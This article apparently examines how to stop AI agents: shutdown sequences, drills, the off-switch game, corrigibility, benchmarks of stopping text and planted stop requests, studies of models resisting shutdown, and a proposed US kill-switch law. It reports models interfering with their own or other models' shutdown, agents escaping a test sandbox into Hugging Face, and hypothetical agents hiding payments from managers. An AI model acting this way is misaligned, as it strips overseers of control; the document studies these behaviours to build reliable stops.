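Even the stop command can fail. Guidance on the website of ServiceNow, which makes software for managing business tasks, covers agents that remain "In Progress" after a user cancels them. An administrator then has to find the underlying job and terminate it directly. After pressing the button, staff at the purchasing company should therefore look for the agent's process and network connections rather than rely on the status on the screen.

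AgentValet, a small vendor, says its kill switch suspends all the agents in an account but does not disconnect them from outside services or delete their stored credentials. The company deliberately provides no button to reactivate them all at once, so customers have to restart each agent separately as they confirm that it is safe. This is a sensible precaution, because such a button would also restart the agent that caused the problem.

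### The order of a shutdown

The leftovers matter less if the company shuts things down in the right order. For a purchasing agent that has gone badly wrong, a reasonable sequence would be:

1. Set the gateway to refuse all the agent's payments, and ask the bank to revoke its credential. This limits the loss while staff do the rest.
2. Stop the issuer from giving the agent new tokens, then revoke its existing tokens and those of its sub-agents. If staff did this the other way round, the agent could replace each token as they revoked it.
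3. Turn off scheduled jobs and automatic restarts, so that the hosting system doesn't launch a new copy of the agent.
4. Isolate the agent and save its memory and logs for the investigators.
5. End its process and those of its sub-agents.
6. Compare the gateway's records with the bank's and settle any unfinished payments.

If the agent is sending confidential data to an outside server, isolation should come first, because more data can leak every second and revoking a bank credential won't stop the transfer.

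After the first two steps, the agent no longer has the credentials to clean up its own work. This is deliberate, since nobody should rely on a hijacked agent to do that. The company needs a separate cleanup program, written in ordinary code, with a credential that lets it look up and cancel payments but not create them.

What that program should do depends on how far a payment has got. Suppose the stop interrupts the $4,800 order from the paper supplier:

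| When the stop happens | What is left unfinished | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the gateway sends the order | $4,800 of the budget is reserved | Release the reservation |
| After sending, before the bank replies | The bank may or may not have paid | Keep the reservation and look up the order by its identifier |
| After payment, before the accounts record it | The invoice still looks unpaid | Mark it as paid |
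| After the accounts record it | Nothing, but the order may be unwanted | Ask the supplier for a refund |

The third row is the most dangerous if staff are in a hurry. An agent that restarts with the invoice still marked as unpaid may pay it again. The bank will recognise the duplicate if the new order carries the old identifier, but an agent that has lost its memory may generate a new identifier.

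Only some of these steps are rollbacks, which return a system to its earlier state. A database can automatically undo a group of changes that it has not yet made permanent. A company cannot undo a bank payment this way and has to seek a refund, which the supplier can refuse. Someone who sends an email can correct it but usually cannot retrieve it. Companies can make more actions reversible by delaying their permanent effect, as Railway now does with its 48-hour wait before deletions.

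For the purchasing agent, making no payments is a safe state, at least for a day or two. Other agents need a different one. If an agent controls the cooling in a server room, switching off the fans along with the agent could destroy the equipment. The stop should instead hand control to a simple thermostat or set the fans to a fixed high speed. The system's designer has to choose this state beforehand and make sure the fans can reach it without the agent's help.

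### Chips that need a licence

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed a way to stop AI systems at the hardware level. Advanced chips would run only with a valid operating licence. Withholding the licence would deny an AI system the computing power it needs, whatever software it used and whoever wrote it.

Such a licence could work like a credential token. The authority would sign a statement naming the chip and an expiry date, and the chip would check the signature before running. With 30-day licences, a chip could keep running for up to 30 days after the authority decided to stop it. Daily licences would shorten this delay to a day but make every data centre depend on daily renewals. Withholding a renewal would also stop all the work on a chip, not just one agent.

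The idea is still a proposal, as Axios described it after the Hugging Face incident. Versions of the technology already exist, but CNAS says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. The countries with access to advanced chips would also have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge chip included the mechanism. Even then, a requirement for new chips would not affect the chips people already own.

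### Stopping someone else's agent with text

The purchasing company can revoke its agent's credentials, but a website under attack from a stranger's agent has fewer options. If the agent uses a commercial model, the model's provider can close the attacker's account. Feldgoise and colleagues also list blocking the attacker's network address or the software that runs the model. Each of these three measures requires somebody to identify the account, address or software first.

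A website controls the text that a visiting agent reads. Attackers use such text to hijack agents and make them do harm, and a defender could try to use it to make a harmful agent stop. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures how well this defense works.

The benchmark has 550 harmful prompts covering eight kinds of task, including harassment, collecting personal data and scanning websites for weaknesses. The researchers wrote the prompts using ten known jailbreak patterns, which are ways of wording a request so that a model doesn't refuse it. The agents worked on copies of seven websites, and the researchers put the stopping text on the second page each agent visited. They compared four kinds of text:

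- a handwritten command to stop
- a legal warning that cited real computer misuse laws
- a string of characters that software had optimised to make a model refuse
- AutoGuard, a hidden passage meant to lead the model to conclude that its task is illegitimate

The researchers created AutoGuard by having one language model draft passages, which they then tested on agents. An algorithm compared 100 successful passages and chose the one that worked best across several models. The final tests used none of those models.

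The researchers tested Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6 as ordinary text agents, agents that also processed images, and agents instructed to ignore any signal to halt. They also tested a version of Qwen3.5 modified to remove its refusals. A run counted as a success only if the agent stopped on first reading the text, before doing anything harmful. The percentages below exclude runs in which the agent had already refused on its own.

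| Text on the page | Hostile agents halted, average | Legitimate tasks completed with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| Handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |

Results varied widely between models. AutoGuard halted 98.1% of runs with the image-reading version of Grok-4.3. Across all four texts, the average halt rate was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 but only 8.9% for Gemma4, which completed 99.5% of the harmful tasks without a stopping text. A website can't choose which model its attacker uses, so the worst result matters at least as much as the best.

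The modified Qwen3.5 model never refused a harmful request on its own, but AutoGuard halted it in 39.5% of runs, the handwritten command in 36.4%, and the legal warning in only 0.2%. Lee and colleagues think that removing the refusals changed how the model responds to its user, but not how it responds to text from its surroundings. The legal warning depends on the model's tendency to obey the law, which the modification had apparently removed.

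When agents had instructions to ignore halt signals, AutoGuard halted only 16.4% of runs, about twice the 7.7% halted by the handwritten command. An attacker writes the agent's instructions and can easily add such a line, so 16.4% is a better guide than the 47.1% average to how AutoGuard would perform against a prepared attacker.

Even that figure assumes the agent reads the text. The researchers guaranteed this in every run that got past the first page, to measure obedience separately from delivery. A real agent might never visit the page, or its software might cut the passage out. If only half the agents received the text, the 16.4% would fall to 8.2%. The researchers also ran each combination only once, and the benchmark measured whether agents stopped, not how much harm the text prevented.

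All four texts badly disrupt legitimate agents. With GPT-5.2, AutoGuard halted half of the hostile runs but cut the share of legitimate tasks completed by 56.7 percentage points. If a shop's website received one hostile agent for every 1,000 legitimate ones, AutoGuard would cause about 567 legitimate tasks to fail and would halt the hostile agent half the time. The shop would therefore lose more than 1,100 legitimate tasks for each attack it stopped. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only where an attack would do most harm, such as on payment pages. But interrupting a customer on those pages loses the shop a sale.

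Stopping text works because models follow instructions in the material they read, the same weakness that lets a malicious invoice hijack the purchasing agent. Developers are trying to remove that weakness, and each success will probably make stopping text less effective. Lee and colleagues regard such text as a stopgap until websites have an authenticated channel for giving agents rules. Such a channel would help with agents whose operators want to obey the rules, but an attacker could still ignore it.

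### Models that anyone can download

Gemma4 and Qwen3.6 are open-weight models, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. If an attacker's agent uses a model through Anthropic's or OpenAI's service, every decision it makes requires a call to that company's servers, and the company can cut the agent off by refusing the next call. A downloaded model makes no such calls, so its developer can't cut the agent off this way and may not know that the attacker exists.

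The developer can't recall the model either. Taking it off a hosting site prevents new downloads from that site, but existing copies still work and their owners can share them. The version of Qwen3.6 in KILLBENCH has 35 billion parameters, which take up 17.5 gigabytes at four bits each and fit on an ordinary memory stick. The developer could build a check into the software that runs the model, such as contacting a licensing server at start-up, but anyone with the weights could use different software.

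Safety training isn't a substitute, because people who have a model's weights can train it further or edit it. The modified Qwen3.5 in the benchmark was publicly available to download, and the people who modified it had removed the refusals that might have prevented an attack.

Someone can still stop an open-weight agent if they know where it is running. A cloud company can shut down the machine it rents to the attacker, and the police can seize a computer. But each of these actions stops only one copy, and the attacker can start another elsewhere. Controls on licensed chips could in principle stop every copy running on them, but a model small enough to run on an older or unlicensed chip would escape those controls.

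The victim can act without identifying the attacker. Hugging Face contained the July break-in several days before OpenAI told it whose agents were responsible. The same response would have worked just as well against a downloaded model, which has no provider to call.

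## Testing that the stop works

Hugging Face could tell that its containment had worked because the intrusion ended. A company that has never used its kill switch has no such evidence, but it can hold drills to find out whether the switch works before an emergency.

### A drill for the purchasing agent

Suppose the company runs 20 copies of its purchasing agent. For the drill, it connects them to a test account at the bank and gives them hundreds of test invoices, so that every copy is busy when the stop command comes. A stop that works on an idle system can fail on a busy one. For example, if the command joins the same queue as the invoices, and 600 invoices are waiting for an agent that pays two a minute, the agent won't reach the command for five hours.

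At 10:00:00 a member of staff orders the stop. Nineteen copies stop four seconds later without making another payment. A developer started the twentieth by hand and never added it to the company's list of agents, so the order doesn't reach it. It keeps paying until its token expires at 10:04:30, and makes nine more payments.

Staff then search for surviving processes and try each old credential on a harmless request, such as reading a balance, to confirm that the service refuses it. They should look for individual commands as well as agents. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a failure in which the software that runs a model's tools discards the model's reply, but a command from that reply keeps running under an identifier the model never received.

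The drill ends when the agents are back at work. Staff settle unfinished payments, issue new credentials and restart the copies one at a time, checking that none pays an invoice twice. Industrial plants test their shutdown systems in much the same way. Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests* describes a procedure that runs from permits and notifications to returning the system to service and comparing the results with earlier ones. The purchasing company should tell its bank about the drill in advance, but it should probably not tell the on-call responder the exact time, or it won't learn how long that person takes to react.

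A stop can also fail because nobody uses it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who got caught in an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and later died. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. Perez also used two language models to classify reports of harm from AI, and found no stop of any kind in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents.

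### What to measure

The company can summarise the drill with three measures:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | From the order to the last action that took effect | 4 minutes 30 seconds |
| Actions after the order | Actions that took effect after the order | 9 payments |
| Share of agents reached | Agents the order stopped, divided by agents running | 19 of 20, or 95% |

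The copies stopped after about 17 seconds on average, but the slowest copy matters most, so the company should record its time. It should also get the time of the last payment from the bank's records, because a successful command doesn't always have the intended effect. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

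The share of agents reached is accurate only if the count of running agents is complete. The order reached all 19 agents on the company's own list, but the model provider's records of which programs made calls would have revealed the twentieth. The count should also include sub-agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual "kill switch" that would invalidate sub-agents' credentials along with the agent's, and a drill could check whether the services that receive those credentials refuse them.

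The result of a drill also depends on when timing starts. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports on an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox. A total like 2.5 hours can include the time needed to notice the problem, decide what to do and carry out the stop. A drill timed from the stop order measures only the last of these. To measure all three, the company could have a test agent send a payment without a receipt and time how long it takes for somebody to stop the agent.

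### How often to test

HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* distinguishes failures that cause a needless shutdown from failures that prevent a necessary one. Staff notice a needless shutdown at once, but a failure that prevents shutdown can stay hidden until a test or an emergency, so the chance that the system is broken grows with the time since the last test.

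The sample code in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) contains a hidden failure of this kind. Before each step, the agent reads an outside setting and stops if it is "on". If the setting is missing, the agent keeps running, although the post recommends fail-closed controls. An operator who misspelled the setting's name would have no working switch and no sign that anything was wrong. If a missing setting stopped the agent instead, somebody would notice the mistake within minutes.

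A drill would also reveal that changing the sample's setting from outside a running agent doesn't affect that agent. The sample keeps the setting in an environment variable, which a program receives when it starts. For real deployments, Hemingway suggests a separate data store or a feature-flag service, either of which would avoid this problem.

Engineers of industrial shutdown systems calculate how often to test. Let λ be the number of hidden failures per year and T the number of years between tests. At time t after a successful test, the chance that the switch is broken is about λt. This chance rises steadily from zero to λT, so on average

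chance of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2.

With one hidden failure every ten years, λ is 0.1 per year. Yearly tests give a 0.1 × 1 / 2, or 5%, chance that the stop fails when needed, and monthly tests give about 0.4%. The approximation works only when these chances are small. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that it also assumes the system is as good as new after each test.

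That last assumption fits valves better than software. A kill switch doesn't wear out, but it can stop working when somebody moves the agents to a new host or replaces the login system. The company should test the switch after every such change as well as on a fixed schedule. It also needs to test much more often than emergencies occur, or it will first discover failures during an emergency.

Frequently testing one part of a system does little for the rest. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* considers a valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year. With a full test every four years, the chance that the valve fails when needed is 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months cuts this to 1.5%. Even constant partial testing couldn't bring it below 1.4%, because the faults that the partial test misses would stay hidden for up to four years.

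The purchasing company's stop also has several parts, including the alert, the stop command and the bank's revocation of the credential. Suppose each has one hidden failure every ten years on average, and the company tests the first two monthly but the bank's part only yearly. The chance that a part is broken when needed is then roughly 0.4% for each of the first two and 5% for the bank's, or 5.8% in total. Testing the first two every day would reduce the total only to about 5%, so the company would do better to persuade the bank to take part in more drills.

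### What a run of clean tests can show

By the rule of three, n trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the 704 attacks that Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel refused, the bound is 3/704, or about 0.43%.

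Drills alone rarely provide that many trials. A year of clean monthly drills is consistent with a stop that fails 22% of the time. To support a hidden failure rate of one in ten years with the same confidence, the company would need 30 years without a hidden failure. The 0.4% calculated above therefore depends on an assumed rate that the company can't confirm from its own drills. Plants can pool records from many similar valves, but a company that has built its own kill switch has no similar records to pool.

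Automated tests on copies of the system can provide more trials and are the best way to find intermittent faults. One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten runs, with no known cause. A single test has a 90% chance of missing a fault that appears in a tenth of runs, and the company would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of catching it.

A clean record can also have nothing to do with the control. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) reports that no agent exposed to an attacker's instructions attempted the attacker's goal in 209 decisive trials. The paper gives an upper bound of 1.8%, using a slightly more cautious formula than the rule of three. But the agents didn't attempt the goal even without access controls, so the result reflects how the models behaved, not whether the controls worked. A drill can mislead in the same way if the agent happens to finish its work just as the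 stop order arrives. The company should run the same invoices without a stop to confirm that the agent would have kept paying.

The rule of three also requires independent trials of the same kind. In a test of Anthropic's monitoring that Axios describes, researchers ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. A company that tested its alert with only one of those eight could repeat the test many times and see a perfect record. If an alert misses half of all attacks, it hardly matters whether the stop command that depends on it fails 0.4% or 5% of the time.

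An attacker who adapts violates the rule's assumptions more seriously. If one of 1,000 routes past the kernel's check is open, an attacker who picks a route at random each time succeeds in 0.1% of attempts and has about an even chance of failing 704 times in a row. An attacker who remembers which routes have failed will get through within 1,000 attempts, and one who has read the code may need only one. The 0.43% bound applies only to further attacks like those in the test, and a real attacker has no reason to stick to those.

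### The off-switch game

An agent that can plan might itself be such an adversary, if it has a reason to avoid being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent would have such a reason. The agent in the paper aims to do what is best for a human but isn't certain what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow the plan or switch the agent off.

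Suppose the purchasing agent is considering a bulk order that has a 90% chance of making the company $10,000 and a 10% chance of losing it $20,000.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 | 7 |
| Wait for a perfect human | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |
| Wait for a human who errs 20% of the time | 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 | 6.8 |

Waiting is worth 2 more than acting when the human makes no mistakes, because the human then blocks the order only if it would lose money. If the human is wrong a fifth of the time, the blocked good orders cost more than the blocked bad orders save. Waiting is worth 0.2 less than acting in that case, so the agent has no incentive to leave the switch alone. The two options are worth the same when the human is wrong about 18% of the time.

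The more confident the agent is, the fewer errors the human can make before waiting becomes the worse choice. If the order is good with probability 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting for a perfect human is worth 9.9, so waiting is better only if the human is wrong less than 2% of the time. An agent that is certain of the order's value gains nothing from waiting, and does worse by waiting if the human might make a mistake.

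Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version for an agent whose beliefs about the action's value U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting, compared with the agent's best alternative, is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow the action's value. The second term is the loss the agent would expect if the human overruled it at random. In this model, people err mostly when little is at stake, so a flat 20% error rate may be too pessimistic for a large order.

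This suggests building agents that are uncertain about what people want. An agent that is less certain than its evidence warrants will leave its off switch alone more often, but it will also be less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

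Both analyses cover a single decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the agent can learn about the action's value only from the human's choice. An agent with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. The assumption that the agent wants what is best for the human matters even more. An agent whose only goal is to clear overdue invoices gains nothing from a manager's veto, however good the manager's judgement.

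### Corrigibility

Nate Soares and colleagues called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists the four conditions from their 2015 paper. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as the system changes.

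Obeying a stop order is not enough to meet these conditions. A purchasing agent might stop whenever a manager tells it to, but hide duplicate payments so that the manager never gives the order. That agent meets the first condition but not the second, and a drill that begins with a stop order would not detect the failure.

The conditions are also hard to build in. Soares and colleagues tried to change an agent's goals so that it would accept being switched off but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no particular reason to protect the switch, and a small advantage to either option could decide which it chooses.

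In a related result, Elliott Thornley later proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent the press, and one with the opposite preference will try to cause it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows from interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad replies that some natural solutions reject this assumption. He also argues that neither the theorems nor the experiments so far show that it would be hard to stop an agent that was about to cause a catastrophe.

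### Asking a model to stop

According to Thorstad, Palisade Research found that three leading models interfered with their own shutdown in 88% to 95% of tests. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for one and 2% for another, but only to 72% for the third. Thorstad notes that the study covered a single task with nothing harmful at stake, and that Google DeepMind researchers eliminated the behaviour in three models by giving clearer instructions. In April, Fortune (2026) described a working paper from two University of California campuses in which all seven models tested acted to keep another model from being shut down.

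The newest rates of noncompliance are much lower. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into recorded agent sessions and gave each model a way to check the request's signature. Across 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers.

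The signature check seems to help. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2, including a separate test in which the researchers hid an unauthorised request to stop in a file or query result that the model read. The model was not supposed to stop in that test.

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
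| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, a model can't verify that a request is genuine. Qwen ignored every planted request but also almost half of the real ones, while Gemini followed nearly all the real ones and most of the planted ones. An attacker could therefore halt a company's payments by planting a request for Gemini to follow. The signature may not explain all of the improvement, because the version with the check also named the trusted operator and reminded the model that it could verify the request.

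A verified signature didn't guarantee compliance either. In the developer conversations, 61% of the failures came after the model had verified that the request was genuine. Some models said they wanted to finish the task first. In most failures on the coding and command-line tasks, the model issued another command without refusing to stop. A drill should therefore count the agent's actions after the order and give little weight to its reply.

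Gemini's results also show that a bound from the rule of three may not hold on a different kind of test. Gemini had no failures in about 3,000 tests on developer conversations, which would put its failure rate below 0.1%, but its rate on Terminal-Bench 2 was 1.1%.

Biyani and colleagues tested only whether a model complies with a request to terminate, not whether it would try to prevent the request. They also note that a reply agreeing to terminate doesn't show that the process has ended permanently.

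### Stopping an agent that ignores the request

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) compares asking agents to stop with enforcing the stop. Agents running on older models were partway through a server health check when a message told them to halt. The two OpenAI models stopped in none of 40 runs and issued about 2.5 more commands on average, which was roughly the rest of the task. They carried on even when they acknowledged the message, which they did every time it arrived in the conversation but never when it came at the end of a command's output. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs.

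Munirathinam then added ordinary code outside the model that ended the agent's loop as soon as the halt message appeared. In a test with six models, this stopped all 120 runs, while relying on the models to comply stopped 23%. This result is unsurprising, because the code could end the loop whether or not the model complied.

An instruction to permit shutdown therefore can't serve as a kill switch, because it works only if the model follows it, and the rates above show that the model sometimes doesn't. A request can still help the agent finish in an orderly way. The purchasing company could send its agent a signed request to complete the current payment, wait 30 seconds, and then revoke the agent's credentials and end its process regardless of its reply.

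To check that the second part doesn't depend on the first, the company can replace the agent in some drills with a simple program that keeps requesting payments and ignores every message. A stop that works on this program doesn't need a model's cooperation. But the program can't look for a way around the switch, as a capable agent might, so the company also needs people to look for one. Axios reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about.

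## Shutdown ordered by a government

A company that runs an agent can usually stop it without anyone's permission. A government might still want the power to order a stop, in case a developer refuses to act or an incident spreads beyond the systems any one company controls. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give this power to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Lieu has posted a draft, dated 13 July, that sets out the procedure.

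### Which companies would need a switch

The bill applies to companies that operate an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates one. To be covered, a company must also offer that system to others, for example as a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

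At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, enough to run about 23,000 chips for 90 days. If cloud prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computing before reaching the limit.

The purchasing company doesn't sell an AI system, so it would not need a switch under the bill, though its model provider might. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava of the law firm Reed Smith expects few companies to reach the revenue threshold.

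The revenue test could exempt the newest models, which are often the most capable. If a company released a model in January 2027 and earned $1 billion from it that year, the bill would not apply to that model until January 2028, unless "technology" means a whole product line instead of one model. DHS could close this gap, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

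Each company would have to maintain four capabilities:

| Capability | What would happen to the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Stop the model's inference | It could make no new decisions |
| End users' access | It would lose the model, though the provider could still run the model for an investigation |
| Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use | It would lose the model only if its account or behaviour matched |
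| Shut the system down | It would lose the model, along with every other customer |

Either the company or DHS could identify the accounts to suspend. All four capabilities act on the model, so none would disable a stolen bank token.

When DHS writes the detailed rules, it would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving a service that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. DHS would have 90 days to issue the rules but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, so companies might have to build their switches before they see the standards. The draft doesn't explicitly require drills, so unless DHS adds them, a company could rely on a switch it has never tried.

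### What counts as an incident

DHS could issue an order only after a "covered incident", which means one of four things happening outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate search for a system's weaknesses):

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
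- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The draft's examples of losing control include a system altering safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

These definitions cover both disasters and minor incidents. If the purchasing agent split a $9,000 invoice to avoid a manager's review, it would arguably be pursuing a goal that its operator did not intend. Read literally, the bill could require the model's provider to report this to DHS. An order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", so DHS could hardly shut down the whole model over one invoice. But a provider with millions of users would need a clearer rule about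 what to report.

### From the order to the appeal

The procedure would run as follows.

1. The company reports a covered incident to DHS within 15 days of becoming aware of it. DHS doesn't have to wait for this report and could act on information from a victim.
2. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then determines whether a covered incident has occurred. The other two officials don't have to agree.
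3. If one has occurred, the Secretary can order the company to act, using any of the four capabilities.
4. As soon as practicable, the company preserves the model's weights and telemetry (the data a system records about its own operation), notifies operators and users where it can, and confirms to DHS that it has carried out the order.
5. DHS checks the confirmation through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.
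6. DHS sends Congress a report on the incident and the order.

Preserving the weights lets investigators rerun the model and try to reproduce what it did. But they would also need the purchasing agent's instructions, memory and tool results to understand why it made a particular payment. Much of that material is on the purchasing company's computers, and the order applies only to the provider.

The inspection in step 5 matters because a company can send a wrong confirmation in good faith. In the drill of 20 purchasing agents, the company's own list omitted the one agent that kept paying.

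A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and no reply counts as a refusal. For example, if DHS orders a shutdown at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the company petitions at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, and DHS never replies, the petition is refused at 9 a.m. the following Monday, after a week without the model.

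The company also has 60 days after the order is issued to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it. The draft doesn't require the company to petition DHS first and sets no deadline for the court's ruling. Federal appeals courts can ordinarily suspend an agency's order while they consider a case, and the draft doesn't remove that power, so an urgent request to the court might work faster than the petition.

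The draft also sets no end date for an order and no procedure for lifting one. A company that has fixed the problem that prompted the order would still need DHS's permission to restart, or a court to overturn the order. Congress could address this by making each order expire after, say, seven days unless DHS renews it and explains why.

### What defiance would cost

After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that earned $500 million a year from its system would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A company that earned $20 billion a year would take in about $55 million a day and have about $35 million left after paying the full fine. The bill also lets DHS refer a case to the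 Attorney General, who could seek a court order. For the largest developers, that order might be a stronger threat than the fine.

The bill also excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. This is reasonable for a late form, but read literally, the provision could also excuse a kill switch that fails when DHS orders the company to use it, if the company repairs the switch within those 30 days.

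### Would an escape from a test qualify?

In a press release, the sponsors present the bill as an answer to the problems caused by the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The draft does not mention the incident and might not apply if the same thing happened again.

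On a narrow reading of the bill, the testing exclusion rules out the Hugging Face break-in. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the incident occurred during an internal evaluation. The agents were still working on their assigned tasks when they broke in, so a company could argue that this happened during structured testing.

On a broader reading, the exclusion covers only what happens inside the test environment. The draft defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. The draft doesn't define "other structured testing", but if the phrase covered everything an agent did after escaping, a company could exempt almost any dangerous run by calling it a test. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*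 (2026) points out that the draft predates the public disclosure of the breach, so its drafters probably weren't thinking of an escape like this one.

The broader reading of the exclusion is more convincing, but it doesn't settle whether the bill would apply, because the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes the model that escaped as pre-release. OpenAI had no customers for that model and no revenue from it, so the company would fall under the bill only if the test for "technology" counted its released models too. The sponsors' own press release refers to cases where "a deployed AI model goes rogue", and Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* also describes the power as applying to deployed models. As currently worded, the bill would probably not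 cover a repeat of the July incident.

Even without these problems, DHS would have to show that the incident matched one of the four definitions. The agents used forbidden means, but they were pursuing their assigned goal of solving security tasks, and a company might argue that this goal was intended. DHS could cite the draft's example of a system altering safety restrictions without permission, but an agent that escapes through a software flaw may bypass a restriction without altering it.

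Congress could remove most of this doubt by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment and by covering unreleased models above the computing threshold. The second change seems particularly important because developers often test a new model's most dangerous abilities before releasing it.

Reporting would also have to be faster. If OpenAI had treated the unauthorised administrator account it found on 5 July as a covered incident, its report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the break-in at Hugging Face ended.

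According to the press release, in a second case the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because their hacking abilities were so advanced. But a dangerous ability is not one of the four kinds of incident, so DHS could not have ordered a shutdown under the draft unless the models had also done something on the list.

### Other measures in the US and Europe

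At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. If it doesn't pass by then, he would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. He will have more influence over the agenda in January because House Democrats elected him caucus chair in November.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act, which is probably Senate bill 5417. It would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States, but the company would decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*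 (2026) reports. Paul suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

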